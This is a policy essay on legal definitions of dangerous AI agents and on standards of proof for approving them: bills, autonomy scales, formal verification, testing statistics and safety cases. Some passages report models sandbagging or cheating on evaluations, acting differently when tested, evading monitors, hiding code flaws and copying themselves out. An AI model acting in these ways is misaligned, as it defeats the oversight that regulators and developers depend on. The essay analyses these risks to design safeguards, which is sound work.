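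The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for Britain by the campaigning non-profit ControlAI, defines a superintelligent system as one that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" by getting round or overpowering the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence, so even a narrow hacking program might qualify if it could disable enough of the state's computers. Nobody can safely test directly whether a system could do such damage, so the bill also restricts work on four "precursor skills" that a regulator could test: breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons.

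The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). The government will not support it but is considering narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* offers another definition, which requires that a system be able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because of the "and", a system that could do only two of these would be legal.

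The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill that the US advocacy group published on 4 December, also starts from what systems can do, listing cyberattacks, help with chemical and biological weapons, and the evasion of human control. The bill would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys these systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. Covering use as well as deployment matters because, under the FRONTIER Act, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to somebody else, so a developer that runs an agent only inside its own offices has not deployed it.

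An earlier model bill on liability, also from the Future of Life Institute (2026), covered only general-purpose systems that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and were powerful enough. A definition that combines several tests covers fewer harmless systems, but a firm can avoid it with a system that fails any one of them, such as a smaller model trained to copy a larger one.

Regulators already have some ways to measure capability. An agent's *time horizon*, as *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains, is the length of task it can complete at a fixed level of reliability, such as 50%. Length is measured by how long a person would need. A law could apply to any agent with a time horizon above, for example, one working day. But the result depends on the tools that testers give the model, so a developer who wanted to stay below the threshold could test it with poor ones. The developer could also train the model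 to do badly on the test's tasks, or the model might underperform without such training. Finally, the regulator would have to test a great many systems to find out which ones the law covers, whereas it can rule most of them out by size in an afternoon.

### How independently it acts

The five levels that Mitchell and colleagues proposed depend on how much of a program the model controls, up to an agent that writes and runs its own code. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also has five levels, but they depend on the user's role. At the first level, the user is an "operator". In the paper's running example, a research report, the operator decides what to look up while the agent suggests search terms. At the second level, a "collaborator" shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. At the third, a "consultant" leaves the planning and the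 work to the agent but gives advice when it asks. The user is an "approver" at the fourth level and only an "observer" at the fifth.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from how capable the agent is and how many tools it has. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy on their scale, while Mitchell and colleagues would place it well below the top of theirs. An agent that writes and runs new code but stops for advice at every stage could rank low on Feng's scale and high on Mitchell's. A law that forbids "highly autonomous" agents would therefore need to specify which scale it uses.

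To apply such a scale, a regulator would examine an agent's settings and logs to see when people step in. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" recording the level. The obvious way to cheat is to have a person approve work without checking it. If the bicycle-shop owner clicks "approve" forty times without reading the letters, a person has formally authorised every step. The British bill deals with this rather well by treating a system as acting independently if the human part is "nominal or perfunctory", or if a person only supplies resources or carries out the system's instructions. A drafter who copied the five user roles would need a further safeguard, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent. A company could then satisfy the rule by having one agent approve another's work.

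Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, a regulator could allow T, then raise the limit as evidence accumulates. Osogami prefers this to judging whether an agent has put the world in a dangerous state, because the world is too complicated to observe fully, whereas developers know what actions their agent can take. The proposal assumes that developers have already removed any single action that would be harmful in normal conditions.

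A limit on the number of actions an agent can take requires a definition of one action. An agent might send a thousand emails in a thousand steps, or write one script that sends them all. A firm that wanted to avoid the limit would choose the script. Under such a limit, a thousand corrections to a spreadsheet would also count as more serious than three commands to a power station. The limit would work best for agents with a short, fixed list of permitted actions, but those are probably not the agents that most need a ban.

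### What it may touch

To apply a permissions rule, a regulator would ask an administrator which accounts, networks and machines an agent can use. Two American proposals take this approach. The AI AGENT Act, a draft from Senator Warner's office (2026), would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission and require agents to show websites that they have valid authorisation. The Stop Rogue AI Act would give organisations that run agents standards for keeping an inventory of every agent, verifying who built it and withdrawing its access at any time, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Representative Gottheimer's office, 2026).

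The inventory comes first because a regulator can't check permissions that the operator does not know about, and Representative Gottheimer's office says that most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their systems. A permissions rule can also be far too broad, covering even an ordinary payroll program because it has access to bank accounts and thousands of people's salaries, though nobody would call it a dangerous agent. The same rule can miss a chatbot that persuades an employee to do something the chatbot has no permission to do itself.

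A firm could get round the rule by dividing permissions among several agents. One agent reads the customer database, a second writes messages and a third makes payments. None of them has enough access to trigger the rule, but together they can do everything a single banned agent could.

### Four systems under five definitions

The table applies a version of each definition to four systems. The chatbot and the coding agent run on the same frontier model, which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The coding agent has production credentials, which let it change software that customers are using. The small open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, runs in a loop that lets it spend from a bank account. The warehouse robot uses a narrow program to move shelves.

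| System | Designed for long-term planning? | Over 10²⁶ operations? | Has one of the British bill's precursor skills? | Acts without step-by-step approval? | Controls money, credentials or machinery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo-summarising chatbot | Perhaps | Yes | Probably, if testers give the model tools | No | No |
| Coding agent with production credentials | Probably | Yes | Probably | Depends on its settings | Yes |
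| Small open-weight model with a bank account | Only if the loop counts | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Warehouse robot | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A sensible default ban would probably cover the coding agent and leave out the chatbot and the robot. The small model is harder to place. It may cause trouble for its owner's bank, but it is unlikely to threaten anyone else unless it is good at fraud or hacking. "Perhaps" appears in its row because the British bill's financial skill includes the ability to "control or direct financial assets" on a scale that could buy services or equipment. Read literally, the bill implies that an owner could give a weak model a forbidden skill just by handing over the password to a large enough account.

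None of the five definitions sorts all four systems correctly without further judgment. The size test does not separate the chatbot from the coding agent, and the permissions test does not separate the coding agent from the robot. A combined definition works better, in which the ban applies to any system that has a dangerous capability and either the independence or the permissions to use it. This would cover the coding agent but not the chatbot or the robot, and it would cover the small model only if someone showed that it was good at committing crimes. Size could still be an easy way to decide which models to test first, provided the regulator could also require tests of a smaller model that looked dangerous.

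### The scaffold problem

Under this combined rule, the chatbot is legal only until somebody connects it to software that carries out its commands. Suppose a regulator approves a frontier model for answering questions, and a small software firm then rents access to it. The firm writes a program that sends the model a goal and a list of commands. The model replies with a command, the program carries it out and sends back the result, and this repeats until the goal is met. The firm adds a file for the model's notes, code that retries failed commands, and a password for the company's servers. This scaffold makes the approved model part of an agent.

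The rule could make a model's developer responsible for whatever people can readily build with the model. Sanders and Casar's summary leans this way, since it includes systems that somebody can "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. An advantage is that there are few frontier developers, and they know their models best. But people can turn almost any capable model into an agent by running it in a loop, so a chatbot's developer would have to meet the standard for agents. The rule would then lose the distinction between acting and answering that made Bengio's original proposal attractive.

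The law could instead apply to the assembled system, which has the independence and the permissions, so a regulator would be examining the thing that might do harm. But there would be many systems to examine. Five models, twenty sets of tools and four approval settings make 5 × 20 × 4 = 400 combinations, and each new version of a model adds eighty more. It is also not always clear who assembled a system, because a user can do it by changing a setting, as the bicycle-shop owner did when she turned off the approvals.

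A third option is to regulate the operator, as the Stop Rogue AI Act would. The operator knows which passwords the agent has and can take them away, but usually cannot find out what the model might do. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers already use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies with little ability to test or fix the model. A rule that bound only operators would make this worse.

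The rule should probably bind the model's developer, the scaffold's builder and the operator, with different duties for each. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* similarly proposed basic responsibilities for each party in an agent's life cycle. Under a default ban, the developer could be responsible for showing what the model can do with good tools, and the approval would list the permissions and the degree of independence that the evidence supports. Whoever builds a scaffold could work freely within that list, but would need a new approval to go beyond it. The operator would have to keep the agent within its limits and keep the logs. The software firm could then let the approved model search a set of documents, if the list allowed that, but could not give it the server password.

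The FRONTIER Act partly does this by treating some changes in how a model is deployed as a "substantial modification", including new features, new ways to fine-tune the model and the release of its weights (its parameters). The definition does not clearly cover a customer who writes an agent loop at home. The bill also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute". Developers would find it hard to rely on this exception because the model chooses the steps in most agents, but it could lead to a long court dispute after an accident.

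Open-weight models make the division of duties harder to apply. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can see when a customer starts sending the model commands to execute, and can cut the customer off. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer can do neither. Biometric Update reports that S. 2938 counts an open-source release as deployment. This seems right for a default ban too, because the developer has no chance after release to show what the model could do inside a scaffold.

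### Modified models and groups of agents

People also change the models themselves. The FRONTIER Act adds the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training. If a developer takes a model that needed 9 × 10²⁵ operations and trains it for another 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. This prevents a firm from avoiding the rule by training a large model in two halves, but it does little about small changes with large effects. Teaching a model to ignore its safety training, for example, might take a tiny fraction of the original compute. A rule would work better if it required a new review whenever a change affects what the model can or will do, regardless of the compute used.

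Any definition that looks at one agent at a time has trouble covering groups. If a regulator limits each agent to 100 actions without a person involved, 300 agents working together can still take 30,000. Osogami points out that running many copies also makes it more likely that one of them will find a harmful shortcut. If each run independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the shortcut, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs finds it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

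A law could add together the actions and permissions of all the agents that work for one operator or towards one goal. That would cover a firm that splits its permissions among several agents, but it would not be enough for the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents formed a group that nobody had planned. To cover such cases, the rule would have to treat agents as a group whenever they can communicate, even if nobody intended them to. Operators would then have a good reason to prevent their agents from communicating with each other.

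### Exemptions

Any default ban needs some exemption for research, because researchers can't study agents that no one is allowed to build. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. The British bill is much stricter, and does not accept as a defence that work towards superintelligence was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". A blanket exemption for research looks unwise, because several of this year's break-ins began in tests. A better exemption would use the same criteria as the rest of the rule, and allow experiments with capable agents only in sealed environments, without real credentials or money.

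Defence is a harder case, because armed forces want agents with the permissions that a ban is meant to prevent. A defence bill before the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The FRONTIER Act excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, while the British bill binds the Crown, and so the armed forces. Governments are unlikely to give up a military exemption altogether. They could at least limit it to a particular military use, rather than exempting a model or a company, so that a developer with one defence contract could not sell the same agent to a bank without approval. A separate military body could still apply the safety standard to exempt agents in secret.

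Exempting narrow industrial control is much easier to justify. The warehouse robot has a fixed task and set of movements, and factories have managed the risks of such machines for decades. The FRONTIER Act excludes the robot automatically because the bill covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A law based on independence or permissions would need to exempt the robot expressly. The exemption should end if the warehouse replaces the robot's controller with a general-purpose model that can also order stock and write to suppliers, even if the robot still moves the same shelves.

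## Fixing the standard of proof

A law that forbids agents "unless proven safe" has to define what counts as proof. Bengio used several phrases in 2023, including "proven safe" in the essay and "convincingly safe" in the Senate testimony, where he also asked for more scrutiny than drugs, transport or nuclear power receive. A mathematician, an aircraft engineer and a judge would interpret those phrases differently. The table lists four definitions that a statute could use, from the strictest to the loosest.

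| Meaning of "proven safe" | What would satisfy it | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A proof that the agent keeps a stated rule within a stated model of the world | A proof-checking program, once people have approved the rule and the model |
| Numerical ceiling | Evidence that the chance of a defined harm is below a set figure | A regulator's engineers and statisticians |
| Safety case | A structured argument that experts find convincing | Experts whom the government employs or appoints |
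| Scientific consensus with public support | Broad agreement among scientists, and public consent | Not yet specified |

### How a proof of safety would work

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Bengio and Russell, gives the most detailed plan for the mathematical route. The plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions change its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the world model and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

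Suppose an agent controls the pump on a water tank, and the specification is that the level must never exceed 500 centimetres. In the world model, inflow raises the level by between 0 and 2 centimetres a minute, and the pump lowers it by 3 centimetres a minute when it runs. The agent checks the level every minute and runs the pump whenever the level is above 490. If the level is at or below 490, it can be at most 492 a minute later. If it is above 490, the pump runs, so the level falls by at least 1 centimetre over the next minute. A tank that starts below 490 can therefore never pass 492.

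This proof covers every possible sequence of inflows over any length of time, which no amount of testing could do. But it depends entirely on the figure of 2 centimetres. If a storm brings in 40 centimetres in a minute, the tank overflows even though the proof is still mathematically valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues would treat unpredictable human behaviour much like the inflow in the example, by allowing a range and making the verifier check all of it. They would also monitor the real system for signs that the world model is wrong, and switch to a simpler backup if any appeared. The guarantee still weakens over time. If the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, the guarantee holds over n steps with probability at least (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is 99.9% for 1,000 steps, but only about 37% for a million. An agent that runs for months would need a much better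 model, or fresh approval at intervals.

The paper also grades each part of the plan. World models range from black-box simulators trained on data to models fully audited by experts or derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. A legislature could write minimum levels into a statute, which would be far clearer than the word "proven".

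*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building the rule into hardware. Developers would supply "proof-carrying code", a program that comes with a formal proof that it obeys certain rules, and powerful chips would run only such programs. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. People would not have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because even a hostile superintelligence cannot validly prove a false theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of these programs would not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover a useful method, then rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached.

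### Objections to the proof route

Many critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified its landing software, but only against bugs in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so even flawless code would leave about four-fifths of the risk. Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was near the limit of research, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part plan just replaces one problem with another, because a developer must then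 convince everyone that the world model is accurate.

Defenders reply that many useful proofs need no such simulation. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, for example, requires no model of the human body. This is a good answer, but the proof would not cover a new pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That is less convincing, because a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan, which is harder than finding one plan that works.

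Harm is also hard to define formally. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this even for a rule like "never give harmful advice", and warn that a simpler substitute may fail once a capable system optimises for it. A comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes a program that sends requests over the internet that each look harmless but together trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule this out, the proof would need to describe every system the program might ever contact, including its bugs.

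Omohundro replied in the same discussion that he mainly wants to prove things about infrastructure, such as that nobody can extract a computer's cryptographic keys. Such proofs would make attacks less damaging, which would reduce L in the earlier arithmetic. But a developer could use them to justify approving an agent only if every system the agent could reach were protected in this way.

A developer only has to prove something about one program, and can design that program to make the proof easy, as with the tank controller. Some critics nevertheless believe that mathematics rules out the whole approach. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that universal verification of AI safety is impossible. That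 is true of a method that must work on all programs. Under a default ban, the regulator doesn't need such a method, because it can refuse any program that arrives without a proof.

The same reply applies to Young's finding, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves all large cases quickly. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible under strict definitions. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent system as one that always matches or exceeds people. An agent that sometimes declines a task a person could do would not meet this definition of general intelligence, but a regulator could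 still approve it.

The size of neural networks is a more practical obstacle. Hatfield-Dodds says even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Dalrymple and colleagues propose leaving the network unverified and instead checking each output before it takes effect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such run-time monitoring is the only approach with demonstrated use in production, but that its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one of the studies, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

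### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs about software used to be rare because they took so much labour. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) lists an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols among the large systems that people have verified, and notes that even makers of aircraft and medical devices seldom use proofs. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) pointed out in February that AI agents had written a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, for under $20,000, and that nobody was verifying it.

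AI is now removing much of that labour. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and it has since passed that level. A small program can check the proofs, so people can use them without trusting the AI that wrote them.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had planned to fund specialised AI through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it changed the plan because general models were improving so fast that many of the same abilities would soon arrive anyway. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that £18 million has gone to tools for modelling and verification instead. The programme had also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but Ammann now thinks timely international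 agreement on this is less likely. The programme's first applications will be in cybersecurity.

The world model and the specification remain hard to get right. As AI does more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and check. An AI could quickly write the proof for the tank, but somebody would still have to find out about the storm. AI can help draft specifications too, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that when software translates plain-language rules into formal ones, the results are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning, so even a valid proof can give false assurance.

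Research on world models is less advanced. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) called sound models of the physical world "challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to early work in which agents learn a model with measurable error, but the general-purpose version is still a proposal.

Regulators could reasonably demand mathematical proof for parts of an agent's surroundings, such as the software that confines it or enforces its spending limit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly argues for securing whatever people can define formally, while accepting that some risks will remain. A statute that demanded proof for an entire general agent would currently ban all such agents.

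### A numerical ceiling and the rule of three

A statute could instead set a maximum probability for a defined harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "societal risk curve", which limits how often accidents of each size may happen. In an invented example, the law might allow one $1 million accident a year, but only one $1 billion accident every 10,000 years. Politicians would choose the curve, and the public could debate its numbers rather than a word like "safe". The regulator's engineers would then decide whether the evidence met the curve.

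Testing is the obvious source of evidence. If an agent fails each trial with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

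| Failure rate to show | Clean trials needed | Failures at that rate, with 10 million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 a day |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 10 a day |
| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 every 100 days |

Dalrymple and colleagues use a looser standard, suggesting that after a million safe miles, a self-driving car's failure rate is probably below one in a million. By the rule of three, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million. A car that failed on average once every million miles would still have a 37% chance of no failures in that distance. If the developer sees one failure in n trials, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below one in a million would take about 4.7 million trials.

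Ten failures a day may be tolerable if each is a badly worded invoice, but not if each is a break-in. Testing can't practically show that the worst failures are rare enough. Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 1% chance of any disaster in ten years of use. The developer would need 300 times as many disaster-free trials as there will be tasks in those ten years. Running as many trials per day as there will be tasks per day, that would take 3,000 years.

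Even these figures assume that the trials are independent and match the conditions in which the agent will be used. Three million tasks generated from 1,000 templates may give a regulator little more evidence than 1,000 trials would, and the upper bound would then be 3 in 1,000. In real use, attackers also search for whatever makes the agent fail, so testing it on a random sample of ordinary tasks will make it look too safe. If the developer updates the model, the old trials were done on a different system. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

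Engineers can sometimes reach lower failure rates by combining safeguards. If two monitors each miss one attack in 1,000, and their misses are independent, together they miss only one in a million. But two monitors built on the same model probably miss some of the same attacks. If the second misses a tenth of the attacks that get past the first, the combined rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if their misses were independent.

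### A safety case that experts accept

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose requiring developers to submit safety cases in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). Safety cases are structured, evidence-backed arguments that identify the hazards, describe the precautions and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies already write them in aviation, medical devices and defence software. Governments would set the risk thresholds, employ experts and outside auditors to judge each case, and hold developers liable if their claims later proved false.

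A safety case can combine a proof about the agent's confinement with test results and limits on its permissions. A safety case is also easier to make for a weak system, since the developer of an agent that handles invoices may only have to show that the agent cannot do serious harm. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues think this makes the approach acceptable to people who disagree about how advanced AI will become.

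This approach depends heavily on the experts. Two panels could reach different conclusions from the same argument, and a developer could fairly complain that it could not know how much evidence would be enough. A statute could reduce this problem by making the panel publish its reasons and answer a specific question, such as whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below a stated figure, though the answer would still be a judgement. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also want large safety margins, because tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. For instance, a panel might refuse an agent that can complete half the steps of a serious cyberattack.

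### Scientific consensus and public support

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers would keep it safe and under control, and strong public support for going ahead. The statement was launched on 22 October 2025, and that day Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Steve Bannon had also signed. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

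The public seems to support the idea. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in the institute's own poll wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In a later poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% supported a prohibition on the statement's terms and 9% opposed it. Both figures come from advocates of tighter rules. They measure support for imposing the prohibition, and there is no agreed way to measure support for lifting it.

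This standard is the loosest because it specifies no evidence, but it could be the hardest to meet. If "broad" meant 90% of researchers, a little over a tenth of them could keep the prohibition in place, and the public might withhold its consent because of worries about jobs rather than safety. The condition also applies to the development of superintelligence in general, so once scientists and the public were satisfied, the prohibition would end for careless developers as well as careful ones.

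Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, records a dispute over the statement's condition "until proven safe". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said he would have stayed silent if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". The condition worried him because he could not see how existing research would continue under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the condition was a concession to people like Ball. Tegmark argued that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a petition, but inspectors enforcing such a ban need to know the minimum age. Mowshowitz signed the statement while doubting that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level,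 but somebody would have to choose that level.

### What aircraft, drugs and cars have that agents lack

Regulators in several other fields already require approval before use, and none demands certainty. For large passenger aircraft, American and European rules require any system failure that would cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure came from the accident record, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of these were due to the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided that rate among them.

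Nobody could test for this directly, because 3 billion failure-free flight hours would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. Engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts, which they know from bench tests and long service. This works for parts that wear out in familiar and largely independent ways, but not for software, because a mistake in the code is in every copy. Aviation authorities therefore don't rely on failure rates for software, so the famous figure doesn't cover the component that most resembles an agent. Instead, they require a more rigorous development process where an error would do more damage.

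US law requires "substantial evidence" that a new drug works, which it defines in terms of adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. Officials have traditionally wanted two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective in one trial, its chance of doing so in both is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 1 in 1,600. Safety is a separate requirement, and officials weigh the drug's risks against its benefits, though people often borrow the phrase "substantial evidence" for AI safety.

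Researchers can measure this because a drug is a fixed substance, taken at a stated dose for a stated disease, and because they can assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo. Still, if a side effect never appears among 3,000 patients, officials can conclude only that it probably affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 (the rule of three), so they keep collecting reports after approval. A general agent has no equivalent of the dose or the disease. Its users can ask it for almost anything, and its developer may change it every few weeks.

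Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Driving is a single activity with a long record of crashes. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so a company would need about 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were no worse than average. The legal benchmark is higher than that, because the average includes drunk and reckless drivers. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from simulation and more common events, such as minor collisions.

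This comparison could work for an agent with one job. A regulator could count the invoice agent's wrong payments and compare them with a careful bookkeeper's. But no person does the job of a general agent, so a regulator would have no one to compare it with. An agent might also work for a million firms at once and make the same mistake at all of them on the same afternoon, which no bookkeeper could do.

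A statute could therefore set the standard of proof for each job and set of permissions. For the invoice agent, a ceiling on wrong payments and a verified spending limit would probably be enough. For a coding agent with production credentials, the regulator could still count ordinary errors, but it would need a safety case for disasters too rare to count. That safety case would include mathematical proof wherever the agent's surroundings are simple enough to model.

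## Producing the evidence before deployment

Suppose a company that sells payroll software wants a coding agent to fix bugs and release the fixes to customers. The agent runs on a frontier model, and the model's developer writes the safety case because it knows the model best. The payroll company agrees to keep the agent within the limits assumed in the safety case.

### Stating the use and listing the harms

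The developer starts with a description of the agent that is narrow enough to test. The agent may change one codebase, run tests in a sealed environment, and release its changes to the live service with a password that expires after an hour. It cannot browse the internet or read anyone's pay records, and after 200 actions it must stop until a person has reviewed its work. Each limit reduces what the developer must prove. For instance, because the agent never sees a web page, the developer doesn't have to show how it reacts to hostile instructions on one, though somebody could still hide such instructions in a bug report.

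The case next sets out how the agent could cause severe harm, either within its permissions or by escaping them. The agent might wipe the live service, save the password somewhere for later, break out of the sealed environment into the company's network, or plant a flaw that lets an outsider redirect salaries. The case has to cover mistakes as well as sabotage, because the agent could also do some of these things by accident.

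Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies the same method to the company's most capable models, including one it had not released. The report lists eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide flaws in code for a later model to exploit, copy itself to outside computers or undermine decisions in a major government.

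Anthropic treats the completeness of its list of pathways as a separate claim that it must defend. This is good practice, but the evidence for such a claim is bound to be limited, since nobody can test for a pathway they haven't thought of. A regulator could estimate how many pathways are missing with a method that ecologists use to count fish. If the developer lists 20 pathways, an outside team working separately lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The two lists contain 23 different pathways, which suggests that about two are missing. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to think of the same pathways.

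### Choosing the argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, or that it would not try to. The fourth kind, meant for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned people's trust.

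Most real cases will combine the first three, because a deliberate disaster happens only if the agent can cause it, tries to, and gets past the safeguards. Suppose a regulator puts the chances at 10%, 5% and 10%. If the three conditions are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. But an agent skilled enough to cause a disaster is probably also good at getting past safeguards. If the safeguards would fail half the time against such an agent, the chance rises to 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400.

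### Evidence that the agent cannot do it

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for the inability argument, using cyberattacks as the example. The developer describes how an attack would unfold, picks tasks that a model would have to complete along the way, specifies how to test them, and explains how the results support the claim that the model can't carry out the attack. For the payroll agent, the developer might build a copy of the company's network and have the model try to break into it, with good tools, plenty of time and no safeguards. If the model fails at every stage, the developer can argue that the real agent couldn't break in either.

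The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs such tests. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research, and has no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

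Given these results, a developer would struggle to argue that an agent built on either model is unable to break into a payroll company. The results do not show that either model could break into any given company, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A developer could have argued that an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol was unable to break into a payroll company, but the argument would have been rather fragile, because AISI notes that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve a model's results.

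A low score is also weak evidence if the model deliberately underperformed. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI has found models can do this when prompted to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, checked for this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the model's written reasoning, which suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. METR also had OpenAI complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. High scores can mislead too, because AISI has caught models cheating on capability tests and treats its count of cases as a minimum.

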